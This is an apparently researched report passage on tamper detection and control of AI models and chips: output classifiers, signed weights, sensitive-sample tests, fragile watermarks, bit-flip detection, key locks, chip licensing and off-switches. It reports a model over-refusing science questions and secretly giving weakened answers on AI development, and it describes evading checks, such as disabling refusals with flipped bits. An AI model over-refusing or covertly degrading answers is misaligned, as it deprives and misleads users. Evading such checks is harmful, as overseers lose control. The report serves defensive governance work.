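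An average can also hide large effects on particular groups of users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports tests by the firm Vals AI in which counting every refusal as a failure lowered Fable 5's overall score only from 75.1% to 74.9%, but lowered its score on graduate-level science questions from 93% to below 60%. A biologist might find the model close to unusable with such a safeguard, even though most users would hardly notice it. Anthropic later adjusted the biology classifiers so that they trigger on far fewer harmless requests.

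Stopping partway through an answer can cause harm. If instructions for treating a poisoning break off before the warning about what not to do, they may be worse than a refusal at the start. A model stopped while changing a company's database could leave it half converted. None of the tests of these classifiers measured this kind of damage, which matters more as people give models longer tasks.

A provider can fall back to a weaker model instead of stopping, much as a Thales module issues a warning before it halts. Most requests that Fable 5's classifiers block can go to Anthropic's next most capable model, which gives the user an answer with less potential for harm. For its Opus 5 models, Anthropic lets users choose between this automatic switch and a pause in which they can reword the request. It still charges for some requests that the classifiers block before any answer appears, to discourage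 coordinated attacks, so an honest user may pay for a false alarm. Even so, this seems better than either extreme for a service people rely on, as long as the weaker model is safe to use on the blocked subject.

The stop also has to be visible to the user. At launch, Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to requests about building advanced AI systems without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reports that this caused a backlash among researchers and developers within hours. Users who don't know an answer has been weakened may build on it instead of looking for help elsewhere, as they could after a refusal. Anthropic soon responded with a statement, reproduced in Hacker News' *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, that such requests would now switch openly to an older model, Opus 4.8.

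## Checks that detect altered weights and refuse to run them

Some programs provide tamper evidence in the strict sense by checking a model's weights, before or while it runs, for any difference from the version the developer released. Anthropic's classifiers, by contrast, inspect a model's output.

### Hashes and signatures

In the simplest check, a user who has the correct hash of a weight file computes the hash of the downloaded copy and compares the two. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits. Changing one bit of a 100-gigabyte weight file changes about half the bits of its hash, and there is no publicly known way to alter a file while keeping its SHA-256 hash the same.

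However, someone who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash posted next to it. A digital signature deals with this problem. The developer keeps a private key secret, publishes a matching public key, and uses the private key to calculate a signature from the hash. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature fits the hash, but only the holder of the private key can make a signature that fits.

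A model usually consists of many files, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into fragments. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a standard way to sign them together. The signing program lists every file and its hash in a manifest, then signs the manifest (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). The signature goes into a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model.

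*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes how a user verifies a signed model. The user first decides whether to trust the signer, and a program checks the signature. The program then computes the hash of each file on disk and compares it with the one in the manifest. The model passes only if all the hashes match. CoSAI recommends checking right after the download and ideally again just before loading, since a file can change in between.

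A valid signature shows only who signed the model and that nobody has changed it since. On OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' training runs by altering a saved copy of the model. If the developer had signed the model after such sabotage, the signature would still have been valid. CoSAI therefore advises developers to sign as early as possible. It also points out that signing doesn't guarantee a model performs well or treats people fairly.

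Checking the signer's identity is as important as checking the hash. Maruseac says security researchers have uploaded malicious models under the name of Meta's Llama to show that a model's name doesn't prove who made it. Anyone can sign a malicious model with their own key, so a user who wants Meta's model has to check that the signature is Meta's.

### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The catalogue shows a "Signed" badge, but the user has to download the signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then run the checking tool. If the check fails, the tool reports the failure, and the user decides what to do.

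OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes how a prototype on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, automatically signs a model during upload, using the identity of the uploader's account. The site then checks the signature and displays the result. This protects against later changes, but users have to trust Kaggle's displayed result unless they run the check themselves.

The check would be stronger if it were built into the software that loads models, which could then refuse to run a model with a bad signature. Google (2025) announced plans in April to bring signing into machine learning frameworks, the programs that train and run models. In OpenSSF's podcast of July 2026, Maruseac still described frameworks that stop when a signature fails as a future possibility. So for most users, the standard can detect altered weights but doesn't yet prevent them from running.

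A signature check protects people who want the genuine model. A hospital can confirm that nobody has altered its copy, and someone who publishes an altered Llama can't give it Meta's signature. This matters because, according to Maruseac, nobody can tell whether a model is malicious by looking at its weights. An organisation can also enforce the check on computers it controls. CoSAI suggests that companies use signatures to decide which models may run on their systems, and an employee who can't change those systems can't skip the check.

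### Testing a model through its answers

A company that runs its model on someone else's servers can't read the weights those servers are using. It could ask the provider for a hash of the weights, but a dishonest provider could send the hash of the original weights while running different ones. A provider might compress the model to save money, for example, or an intruder might alter a face-recognition model so that it identifies anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses as a particular person.

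Ordinary test questions are unlikely to reveal such changes, because the altered model gives normal answers almost all the time. He, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *VerIDeep*, instead search for inputs whose outputs change as much as possible when the weights change. They call these sensitive samples. In slightly simplified notation, the sensitivity of an input x is

S(x) = ‖∂f(W, x)/∂W‖²

where f stands for the model's outputs and W for its weights. The expression between the bars gives the rate at which each output would change if each weight moved slightly. Unlike in training, the weights stay fixed, and the program adjusts the input. It starts from an ordinary picture and changes the pixels in small steps to increase S, stopping before the picture looks unnatural.

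A model's owner can check a hosted model for altered weights by recording the original model's answers to a few sensitive samples and later comparing them with the hosted model's answers to the same samples. A sensitive sample is an input for which a small change in a weight causes a large change in an output score. Suppose tampering changes one weight by 0.02. If an output score for an ordinary photograph changes by 0.1 per unit change in that weight, the score changes by only 0.002, and the model's answer stays the same. If the rate is 50 for a sensitive sample, the score changes by about 1, which may be enough to change the answer.

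One sample can't cover every weight, because any given picture leaves some of the network's units inactive, and small changes to the weights connected to those units don't affect the output. He and colleagues therefore choose a set of samples that together activate as many units as possible. In one example, ten samples activated about 80% of the units they were tracking.

The table shows how often they detected three kinds of change, in percent, when the hosted model returned only its top answer.

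| Change to the model | 1 sample | 2 samples | 3 samples | 5 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden trigger in face recognition | 94.1 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Stop signs misread as other signs | 87.7 | 99.97 | 99.99 | 100.0 |
| Weights compressed from 32 bits to 8 | 50.3 | 84.7 | 95.2 | 99.1 |

Two ordinary photographs would have revealed the stop-sign change only 10.6% of the time. Compression was the hardest change to detect, probably because rounding alters each weight only a little.

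He and colleagues report no false positives, because an unchanged model always gives the same answer to the same input. This holds for the image classifiers they tested but may not hold everywhere. Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024) found in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* that small rounding errors differ between models of graphics chip and between software versions. An input chosen because it is extremely sensitive might therefore get a different answer after a provider upgrades its servers. Chatbots pose a further problem because they usually choose their words partly at random.

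The method also depends on the provider treating the test inputs like any others. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, tested five schemes of this type and found that a dishonest provider can often recognise the test inputs, although He and colleagues had expected their natural-looking pictures to go unnoticed. Sensitive samples are therefore better at catching intruders, accidents and careless providers than a provider determined to cheat. Attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the software it is running, would in principle give more direct evidence.

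### Watermarks that break

Developers often put a watermark in a model to prove that they own it, so they make it hard to remove. *Trigger-Based Fragile Model Watermarking for Image Transformation Networks* (Robinette, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) defines a fragile watermark, by contrast, as a sensitive mark that breaks upon tampering, like a seal on a medicine bottle. In the paper's system for models that produce images, a special input called a trigger makes the model produce the watermark, and a damaged watermark shows that someone has changed the model.

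This is a *black-box* watermark, which the owner checks by sending inputs to the model. It works much like a sensitive sample. *Neural network fragile watermarking with no model performance degradation* (2022) describes another black-box method, which trains a separate network to generate triggers that react to fine-tuning.

A *white-box* watermark is in the weights themselves, so the owner needs the file to check it. A hash of the file is simpler to check and at least as sensitive to changes. But *Adaptive White-Box Watermarking with Self-Mutual Check Parameters in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) points out that a hash can't locate a change or help repair it. The paper cites an earlier design that stores checking data in the 12 least significant bits of each weight. That design detected all the tampering in its tests, identified the altered blocks and partly restored the model's performance.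 An owner who has a clean copy can just replace the file, but this kind of repair could be useful on a device that can't easily download a new copy.

### Errors that appear while the model runs

A model can pass every check when it loads and change afterwards. Radiation and electrical interference sometimes flip a bit in a computer's memory from 0 to 1 or back, and some attackers flip bits deliberately. Random flips usually do little harm, but a few carefully chosen ones can do a lot. *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) reports that ten chosen flips reduced an image classifier's accuracy from about 70% to 0.18%.

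RADAR checks the weights each time the processor fetches them from memory. It divides them into groups, adds up each group and keeps two bits of information about the sum M:

⌊M/256⌋ mod 2 and ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod 2" gives 0 for an even number and 1 for an odd one. Suppose a group contains the weights 20, −5, 30 and 10. Their sum is 55, so both bits are 0. Each weight has eight bits, and flipping the most significant bit of the 10 turns it into −118. The sum becomes −73, both divisions round down to −1, and both bits become 1. The program compares them with a copy of the original bits in protected memory and finds the error. RADAR fills each group with weights from different parts of a layer and uses a secret key to reverse the sign of some of them, which makes several flips less likely to cancel out.

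The check detected about 9.6 of the ten flips on average. In a simulation on a small processor, it added 0.6% to 1.8% to the classifier's running time, while a standard error-detecting code added almost 10%. For a much smaller network, the check added 3.6% to 5.3%.

When RADAR finds an error, it sets every weight in the affected group to zero. This is crude, but most weights are close to zero anyway, and the attacks work by making a small weight very large. Zeroing brought the classifier's accuracy back to 61–66%, depending on group size. Li and colleagues also considered stopping the system until a clean copy arrived, but chose zeroing to avoid the delay. A moving car may well be safer with a slightly worse vision model than with none.

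Language models are much larger, so checking every weight takes longer. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) instead runs a fixed test text through the model after it has written an answer but before the user sees it, then compares the resulting numbers in the final layer with a stored copy. An altered weight almost anywhere in the model tends to change those numbers.

With a test text of 200 tokens, LM-Fix detected 91.1% to 99.8% of single flipped bits in ten versions of open models, averaging 94.7%, and increased running time by 1% to 7.7%. A text five times as long raised the lowest detection rate to 96.8% but increased running time by up to 28.9%. Most of the missed flips affected the least significant digits of a weight and made no meaningful difference to the model's predictions. An attacker can disable a model's refusals by flipping as few as 5 to 25 chosen bits. Tahmasivand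 and colleagues tried such attacks on one model, and LM-Fix detected all of them.

LM-Fix then finds the damaged weights, calculates their original values from a small amount of stored data and has the model answer again. This repair was more than 100 times faster than reloading the model. If errors keep appearing, LM-Fix alerts an administrator. Users of a hosted model benefit without doing anything, as long as the company running it leaves the check on.

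### Models that need a key

Someone who controls the software can skip a check because the model works without it. The published weights of a locked model, however, give poor answers unless the right key is used in the calculation. *Deep-Lock* (2020) describes a model that needs its key for every query, and contrasts this with an ordinary product key, which a program checks only once. After that check, the unlocked software stays in memory, where someone can copy it.

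*Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification* (2019) introduced *passport layers*, which scale the numbers passing through them by amounts that depend on a secret "passport". These layers were meant mainly to settle disputes about who owns a model, but forged passports also made the model less accurate. Hardware Protected Neural Networks, a 2020 design that Clifford and colleagues describe, put a key inside a trusted chip. The developer trains the model with that key, so only a chip containing it can run the model correctly. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) notes that this design needs special training and is hard to apply to an existing model.

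*LLA* (2025) locks generative models after training by shuffling numbers inside the network. Suppose one step multiplies the values 2 and 5 by the weights 3 and 1 and adds the results, giving 2 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 11. The developer publishes the weights in reverse order, as 1 and 3. An ordinary chip then gets the wrong answer, 2 × 1 + 5 × 3 = 17. A chip with the right key first swaps the two values and gets 5 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 11. In a full-sized model, the ordinary chip's errors would add up over many layers. The design needs only small additions to the chip, but a chipmaker has to agree to make them.

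Clifford and colleagues looked for locks that work on existing chips. Their methods derive a key from a physical fingerprint of the device, such as the time it takes to do certain calculations, its rounding errors, or the state of its memory when it switches on. A program scrambles the weights with this key, and the authorised device unscrambles them as it loads the model. A small image classifier was 95.4% accurate with the right fingerprint and 10% accurate with a wrong one, the same as guessing among its ten categories.

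Researchers have also tested softer locks, which make a model less accurate or slower on the wrong hardware. For example, a language model ran about half as fast on a chip that had to imitate a feature it lacked. The slowdown would matter to a company serving millions of users but hardly to someone who needs a few answers.

The public evidence on robustness is modest. Clifford and colleagues say that none of their locks provides security by itself, and that a knowledgeable attacker with enough effort and access could get around them. They rate the soft locks as moderately hard to bypass and the fingerprints as much harder, especially the memory-based one. Retraining restored some soft-locked models but not others. A wrong key also doesn't always make a model useless. *DNNShield* (2024) reports that random false keys reduced accuracy from about 70% to 10%, but a key with only three wrong values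 left it at about 56%.

Most of these designs are meant to protect a company's property, so they control who can use a model but not what they use it for. If the key is a file, a licensed user can also pass it on, which is a good reason to keep the key inside a chip.

### Harmless changes that look like tampering

Gao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection*, aim to detect any change as sensitively as possible, malicious or not. Most of the checks described here are designed for the same purpose, so they also react to changes an honest user wants to make.

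| Design | Who checks | What follows | Harmless changes that can cause an alarm or lockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed hashes | The user, or the site hosting the file | A failed check; the user or site decides | Any change to the files, including format conversion |
| Sensitive samples | The owner, by querying the hosted model | The owner can complain or move the model | Compression, updates, perhaps new server hardware |
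| Fragile watermarks | The owner, from the file or by queries | A broken mark; sometimes a partial repair | Fine-tuning, compression, updates |
| RADAR and LM-Fix | The system running the model | Repair, or an alert | An update or format change, until the operator stores new reference data |
| Key and device locks | No separate check | Poor or slow answers | For device locks, driver updates, chip revisions and ageing hardware |

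Format conversion is the clearest false alarm. Moving a model from the older pickle format to Safetensors may keep every weight the same, but the new file has a different hash, so the original signature no longer matches. Compression does change the weights, usually with little harm, and He and colleagues count it as tampering because a customer may be paying for the full model. Their method can't distinguish a malicious change from an update the customer asked for, so the customer needs new samples after each update. LM-Fix treats an accidental memory error the same way as an attack, which is reasonable because the model is damaged and needs the same repair.

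A false alarm is worse with a device lock because it can leave a paying customer without a working model. Clifford and colleagues suggest allowing small variations in the fingerprint, though a more tolerant lock will presumably also accept more of the wrong devices. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* covers licensed updates to key-locked models. In its design, each new version stays locked to outsiders, and the authorised user's current key still restores full accuracy.

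CoSAI says that whoever fine-tunes, compresses or otherwise changes a signed model should sign the result. Version 2 of the OpenSSF standard, still in development in July 2026, should make this easier. Maruseac says it will collect all the signed statements about a model in one file, including statements that one model is a compressed version of another. A user could then trace a compressed model back to the original, if they trusted the person who compressed it.

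## Chips that detect tampering or stop without permission

Someone who controls a computer can skip a check in its software, so several groups have proposed building the check into the chips that train and run large AI models. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls such designs hardware-enabled mechanisms. Some need only new firmware (the low-level code that controls a device), as long as it relies on security features in the hardware.

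Most chip security protects a user's secrets from other people, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that the user of these chips may be the attacker. Such an attacker owns the chip and can work on it in a private laboratory for as long as they like. The cryptography in these designs is mostly standard, and the hard part is protecting it from the owner.

### The parts of a protected chip

The designs start with a small security processor, separate from the chip's main computing units, that holds secret keys and controls whether the rest of the chip may run. AI chips already contain similar processors. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), each NVIDIA chip reportedly has 10 to 40 small control processors, some of which can access everything on the chip.

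Each time the chip starts, it checks the manufacturer's signature on the security processor's firmware and halts if the signature is wrong. This is called secure boot. The check uses the same mathematics as a signed model file, but the owner can't simply skip it. The chip can also reject firmware with a version number lower than the one stored in its protected memory, because an old version may have a genuine signature and a known flaw. Petrie and Aarne warn that secure boot doesn't fully withstand physical attacks.

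Attestation lets a chip prove to a verifier what it is running. The verifier sends a random number, and the chip combines it with a fingerprint of its firmware and software, then signs the result with a private key that never leaves the chip. The number is new each time, so the owner can't reuse an old result. Attestation reports what the chip is doing but doesn't restrict it, and a developer can still run other software without attestation. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne wrote that NVIDIA's early version of the underlying technology worked only within a single server, while the largest training runs use thousands of chips.

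A verifier can also time the reply to check where a chip is. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, since the signal has to go there and back. A slow reply leaves the location uncertain, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a regulator could then assume the chip is somewhere it isn't allowed to be. But if someone copies the private key to another chip, that chip can reply instead, and the timing no longer shows where the original is.

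An enclosure protects the keys and circuits from anyone who opens the device. A tamper-evident enclosure may need only seals and cameras, but a tamper-responsive one needs sensors, such as a circuit that detects the change in resistance when someone cuts a fine conducting mesh in the walls. The sensors need a battery whenever the main power is off, including during shipping. Another design derives the secret key from tiny manufacturing variations in the enclosure, so damage to the enclosure changes the key even without a battery. Deriving the key may take seconds, however, so Petrie and Aarne suggest combining this design with active sensors.

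AI chips are harder to enclose than the small cards that guard cryptographic keys. One chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure's walls to cool it. One suggestion is a metal-coated foam that lets air through but blocks any straight path to the chip. Technicians also need to get inside for repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips, the work stopped 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected stops. Putting a whole rack in one enclosure makes installation easier, but then a single break-in exposes many chips, and more parts inside can fail.

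The right response to a break-in depends on what needs protecting. Erasing the keys protects secrets and stops the chip from signing false statements, but the chip can still compute. Designers could encrypt the chip's firmware so that it won't start without the key, but Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker who obtained a single unencrypted copy could revive every chip. To disable a chip permanently, the enclosure has to damage it, for instance by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses or igniting a thin layer of reactive material. In a milder approach, each chip regularly sends an "all OK" signal, and inspectors investigate any chip that stops sending it.

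Permanent damage makes false triggers expensive. O'Gara and colleagues note that even a very low rate matters in a large cluster. If each of 16,000 enclosures went off by mistake once a century on average, there would be 160 false triggers a year, or about three a week. If each one destroyed a chip, the owner would lose 1% of the chips every year. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that a cost increase of 1–2% would be a significant burden in ordinary circumstances, and false triggers alone could cause much of such an increase.

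### Offline licensing

A chip can also stop because its permission has run out, even if nobody has tampered with it. In offline licensing, a *licence* is a signed file that grants a certain amount of use, a *meter* in the chip counts that use, and a *throttle* slows or stops the chip when the allowance is gone. O'Gara and colleagues take these components from *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), a working paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. The chip needs no internet connection because the owner can deliver the licence by any route, including on a storage device.

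Suppose chip 8841 last used licence 4, and its owner asks for more time. The regulator signs licence 5 for chip 8841, granting 720 hours at full speed. The chip checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which rules out forgeries. It also checks that the device number matches its own, so the owner can't use one licence on many chips, and that the licence number is higher than 4, so nobody can reuse an old licence. Then it adds 720 hours to its meter.

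The owner uses 200 hours in the next ten days. Thieves then steal this chip and 999 others, each with 520 hours left. They can't get new licences, but they can still run every chip day and night for almost 22 days, a total of 520,000 chip-hours. After that, under RAND's proposal, each chip would fall to 1% of its normal performance, and an hour's work would take more than four days.

A weekly licence of 168 hours would limit the thieves to 168,000 chip-hours. But if a fault at the licensing office lasted eight days, honest owners whose chips ran nonstop would also lose most of their computing power. The length of a licence therefore determines both how long a stolen chip stays useful and how long an honest owner can keep working without a renewal from the regulator.

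If a licence grants a set number of hours, the owner can save unused hours and run the chip after the licences stop. An owner who receives a 720-hour licence every month but uses only 600 hours has 1,440 spare hours after a year, enough to run the chip nonstop for two months. Petrie and Aarne mention this risk for meters that count clock cycles, and suggest requiring usage reports. A licence that expires on a fixed date avoids the problem, but the chip then needs a clock that its owner can't turn back.

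*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using such licences to pause large training runs. If regulators stopped issuing them, the runs would halt once the chips had used up their existing licences. But licensing would do very little to prevent harmful fine-tuning. Even the longest attacks on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models needed only about 34 chip-hours, less than 5% of one chip's licence in the example. O'Gara and colleagues aim these mechanisms at the handful of developers that train the most capable models, often on more than 100,000 chips.

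### Thousands of small off-switches

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of independent licence checks across each chip, because a single check would give an attacker a single target. Each check is carried out by a security block that controls a small but essential circuit, such as one that sends data left or right. When the chip is switched on, every block has an allowance of zero, generates a random number and waits for a licence signed for that number. The licence raises the allowance, and each authorised operation reduces it by one. At zero, the block stops its circuit, which makes the chip's calculations fail. The blocks have to stop by default because an "off" signal can't reliably reach a chip in an unknown, shielded location.

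To use the chip without permission, someone would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in NVIDIA's H100 chip. The blocks hold only a public key, so they contain no secret to steal.

This redundancy helps against attacks that someone has to repeat on each block. It helps much less against a flaw that all the blocks share or the theft of the regulator's signing key, since either could unlock every block at once. Petrie suggests mixing several types of block, including some that don't use cryptography, and requiring several parties to cooperate in signing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, also doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for the protections that smartcards and payment terminals need against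 electrical eavesdropping.

The design can also stop chips by accident. Because every allowance starts at zero, a power cut would leave all the chips in a data centre waiting for new licences. If the regulator lost every copy of its signing keys, the chips would stop permanently, so Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

An ordinary licence limits only how much a chip computes, while flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would also check what kind of work the chip is doing. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) said that nobody should be able to bypass the check without making the device permanently inoperable, and that decision-makers should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025) sets out a broader version of the idea,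 and a companion report by Petrie and Aarne covers the engineering.

The *guarantee processor* is a small computer that observes the AI chip's work and checks it against a set of rules. A *secure enclosure* surrounds both. Suppose a developer has promised not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The guarantee processor can sign a certificate that a model stayed within the limit, without revealing the exact number of operations or how the model works. Rival governments might accept such a certificate even if they would never let each other's inspectors read their code.

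They would first have to trust the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne want its design to be public, so that anyone can look for back doors and compare the design with scans of randomly chosen chips. A device could also contain three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and act on whatever two of them agree on. Ideally, the processor would be powerful enough to repeat a sample of the AI chip's calculations. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving it the capacity of one of the 192 main computing units in NVIDIA's Blackwell chip, or about 0.5% of that chip's capacity.

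If a guarantee processor relies on measurements from other components, the owner can defeat it by falsifying them. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose an *interlock*, a component that all data and instructions must pass through to enter or leave the AI chip. The interlock can treat the AI chip as a black box, so the manufacturer has to reveal less about it. It can also control which chips work together by encrypting outgoing data so that only approved chips can read it. They roughly estimate that encrypting everything an H100 sends over its fast links to other chips would take computing power equal to about 3% of the chip's own.

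The interlock is especially useful for counting operations across many chips. Each interlock attaches a list to outgoing data of how many operations each contributing chip has done. The receiving interlock merges this list with its own, keeping the higher number for each chip. In Petrie and Aarne's example, chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. With only a running total, A would add B's figure of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. The list contains 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000.

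A developer might try to restart the count by saving a half-trained model and feeding it back in as new data. To prevent this, an auditor could inspect incoming data, or the interlock could accept large amounts only after a delay. Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ in stages would take at least 30 months.

The network card that connects a server to others may be the quickest place to add an interlock. Data-centre operators can replace these cards, and companies other than the chipmaker can build them. But the data that chips exchange over the faster direct links within a rack bypass the network card. To monitor that work, the card would have to read the chips' memory, and Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a sophisticated attacker might be able to falsify what it reads.

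### Changing the rules

A guarantee processor accepts new rules only if enough of the authorised parties have signed them. If five governments share control and an update needs four signatures, no three of them can impose a rule on the others. Small adjustments could need fewer signatures than a complete replacement. An update can change who signs later updates.

An owner could decline to install an update. This doesn't matter if the system only issues certificates, because each certificate shows which rules it covers. To enforce a new rule, Petrie and Aarne would make the chip require a new licence at regular intervals. Each licence would specify the oldest version of the rules it allows, so an owner who ignored an update could no longer use the chip once the current licence ran out, perhaps after three months.

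Whoever signs the licences therefore has power over chips that other people own. If renewals also needed four of the five signatures, any two governments could stop everyone's chips by withholding theirs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) mentions a milder arrangement, in which licensing gives the verifier visibility but no veto. Petrie and Aarne consider a minimum level of service that nobody can revoke, but then nobody could force owners to fix a security flaw in that minimum version. Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper response entirely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger the response remotely.

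### When evidence of tampering is enough

The original memo required chips that become useless if anyone tampers with them. Petrie and Aarne argue that verification can work with an enclosure that only shows signs of tampering. A country that uses flexHEG to verify its promises wants other countries to believe them, so it has to cheat secretly, and the enclosure makes it risk being caught. If it openly abandons the agreement, the others already know, and it has no reason to defeat the verification system.

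Inspectors can detect large-scale tampering by checking a small random sample of chips. Suppose a country alters 5,000 of its 100,000 chips, and inspectors examine 100 at random. They have a 99.4% chance of picking at least one altered chip (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). Even if they recognised the damage only half the time, they would have a 92% chance of finding some. With only 50 altered chips, the chance of picking one falls to about 5%. Tamper evidence therefore works better for enforcing limits on large training runs, which need many chips, than for protecting a model's weights, since a thief may need to break into only one device.

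The limits on a chip must hold even when its owner no longer cares about being caught. A government could expel the inspectors, open the enclosures and remove the limits. The broken seals would prove the tampering, but the chips would keep working. To enforce the limits without inspectors, each enclosure must disable its chip before anyone can reach the guarantee processor. The government could also assign thousands of experts to defeat this protection, then apply any successful method to all its other chips.

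This reasoning is convincing, but tamper evidence depends on someone being willing to act on it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise says it must be paired with enforcement. Ansari nevertheless considers tamper evidence the right standard, and compares it to the International Atomic Energy Agency's work, which involves inspecting nuclear facilities without being able to switch them off. Tamper evidence seems the more realistic goal for now. Petrie and Aarne themselves think states can probably defeat today's best enclosures, and say it is hard to estimate how much it would cost a state to defeat each additional device.

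### Comparing the main reports

CNAS published the most optimistic of the early reports. It pointed out that chips in phones, games consoles and data centres already use many of the necessary functions, and proposed building on them in stages. Exported AI chips would first get a simple licence through a firmware update, then tamper evidence, and eventually full tamper-proofing. CNAS also distinguished between attackers who spend little, those who spend a lot but want to stay hidden, and those who don't mind being discovered.

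The RAND paper concentrates on two mechanisms, offline licensing and fixed set. Fixed set allows fast connections only within an approved group of chips, so that nobody can combine many small groups into a large cluster. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes the RAND paper as the most comprehensive study of such mechanisms. RAND found that the H100 already counts its own operations and data transfers. But according to Ansari's summary, RAND also warned that the chip's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack", because NVIDIA designed them for customers sharing a cloud service.

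O'Gara and colleagues based their report on an August 2024 workshop that included hardware security specialists. The report reads like a research agenda, with open questions about what a meter should count, how to check licences across hundreds of thousands of chips, and whether existing components will stay secure once they become valuable targets. The researchers favour mechanisms that operators can add to existing chips, because major design changes could take years.

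The same few people wrote much of this work, so the agreement between the reports is weaker evidence than it looks. Kulp led the RAND paper and co-led the workshop report, which Petrie helped write. Aarne co-wrote the CNAS report and the flexHEG reports. Several of these authors also acknowledge the difficulties. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which Kulp co-wrote, says on-chip verification faces "severe, unsolved hardware security challenges".

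### What exists and how long the rest may take

Commercial AI chips already have signed firmware, attestation and built-in counters. Intel sells licences that unlock extra features on some of its processors. Tamper-responsive enclosures are also on sale, but for cryptographic equipment. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the highest US security rating, from IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public break of these devices, though someone had broken an older IBM model.

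Prototypes are much rarer. Petrie and Aarne mention an early flexHEG device that measures a chip's power use, and an enclosure that uses radio waves to sense intrusion. The enclosure's developers had tested it only with metal probes. Ansari found that, as of April 2026, nobody had manufactured the full flexHEG design or Petrie's off-switches, or tested them against physical attacks.

Estimates of the time needed vary with what they include. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives 1 to 3 years for secure cryptographic functions on AI chips and 1 to 5 years for tamper-evident chips. CNAS estimates that leading companies would need 18 months to 4 years to make on-chip mechanisms secure enough.

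Petrie and Aarne think flexHEG could be in use within 2 to 4 years if it proves easy to add to existing hardware. They estimate that building it into new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts, with 1 to 4 years to change the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to replace older ones in frontier work. They had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres then being planned. By their figures, only the add-on approach could have met that date, and only if work had begun immediately and taken the minimum 2 years.

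Ansari's paper, the broadest assessment of readiness, rates 20 mechanisms from "currently deployable" to "speculative" and considers how useful each would be in different settings, such as domestic regulation or an international treaty. Most of the mechanisms that are ready now are administrative, relying on cloud companies' records, export controls and inspections. On-chip counting of operations, flexHEG and hardware off-switches would be among the most useful for a treaty, but all still need research and development. Giving several governments joint cryptographic control over training runs is speculative. Physical inspection, however, is both available now and central to a treaty, which is another reason to start with tamper-evident enclosures.

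These ratings are one researcher's judgement of published work, and Ansari acknowledges that secret projects may be further ahead. The estimate of 6 to 8 years or more for the least mature mechanisms is mostly the CNAS report's 18 months to 4 years of development plus another 4 years for the chips to become widespread, so it provides little new evidence. Still, the central finding doesn't depend on exact dates, because the most demanding designs had not yet become chips that anyone could test.

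Delay matters because governments can most easily require such features while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. In Ansari's scenarios, this advantage fades between about 2032 and 2036. Six to eight years from April 2026 would be 2032 to 2034, which falls within that period. The scenarios are illustrations, not forecasts. A more certain harm of waiting, which O'Gara and colleagues point out, is that manufacturers are producing growing numbers of chips without these mechanisms, and those chips will be harder to govern later.

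## Failures of chip-level disabling and the dispute over requiring it

A chip that can switch itself off may fail to stop when it should, or stop when nothing is wrong. Nobody has run a data centre full of such chips, so most of the evidence about how they would fail comes from phone networks, games consoles and older security hardware. In December 2026, the US Congress was close to requiring location checks on exported AI chips, and some opponents had argued that this would mean building in kill switches.

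### Break-ins, lasting flaws and stolen keys

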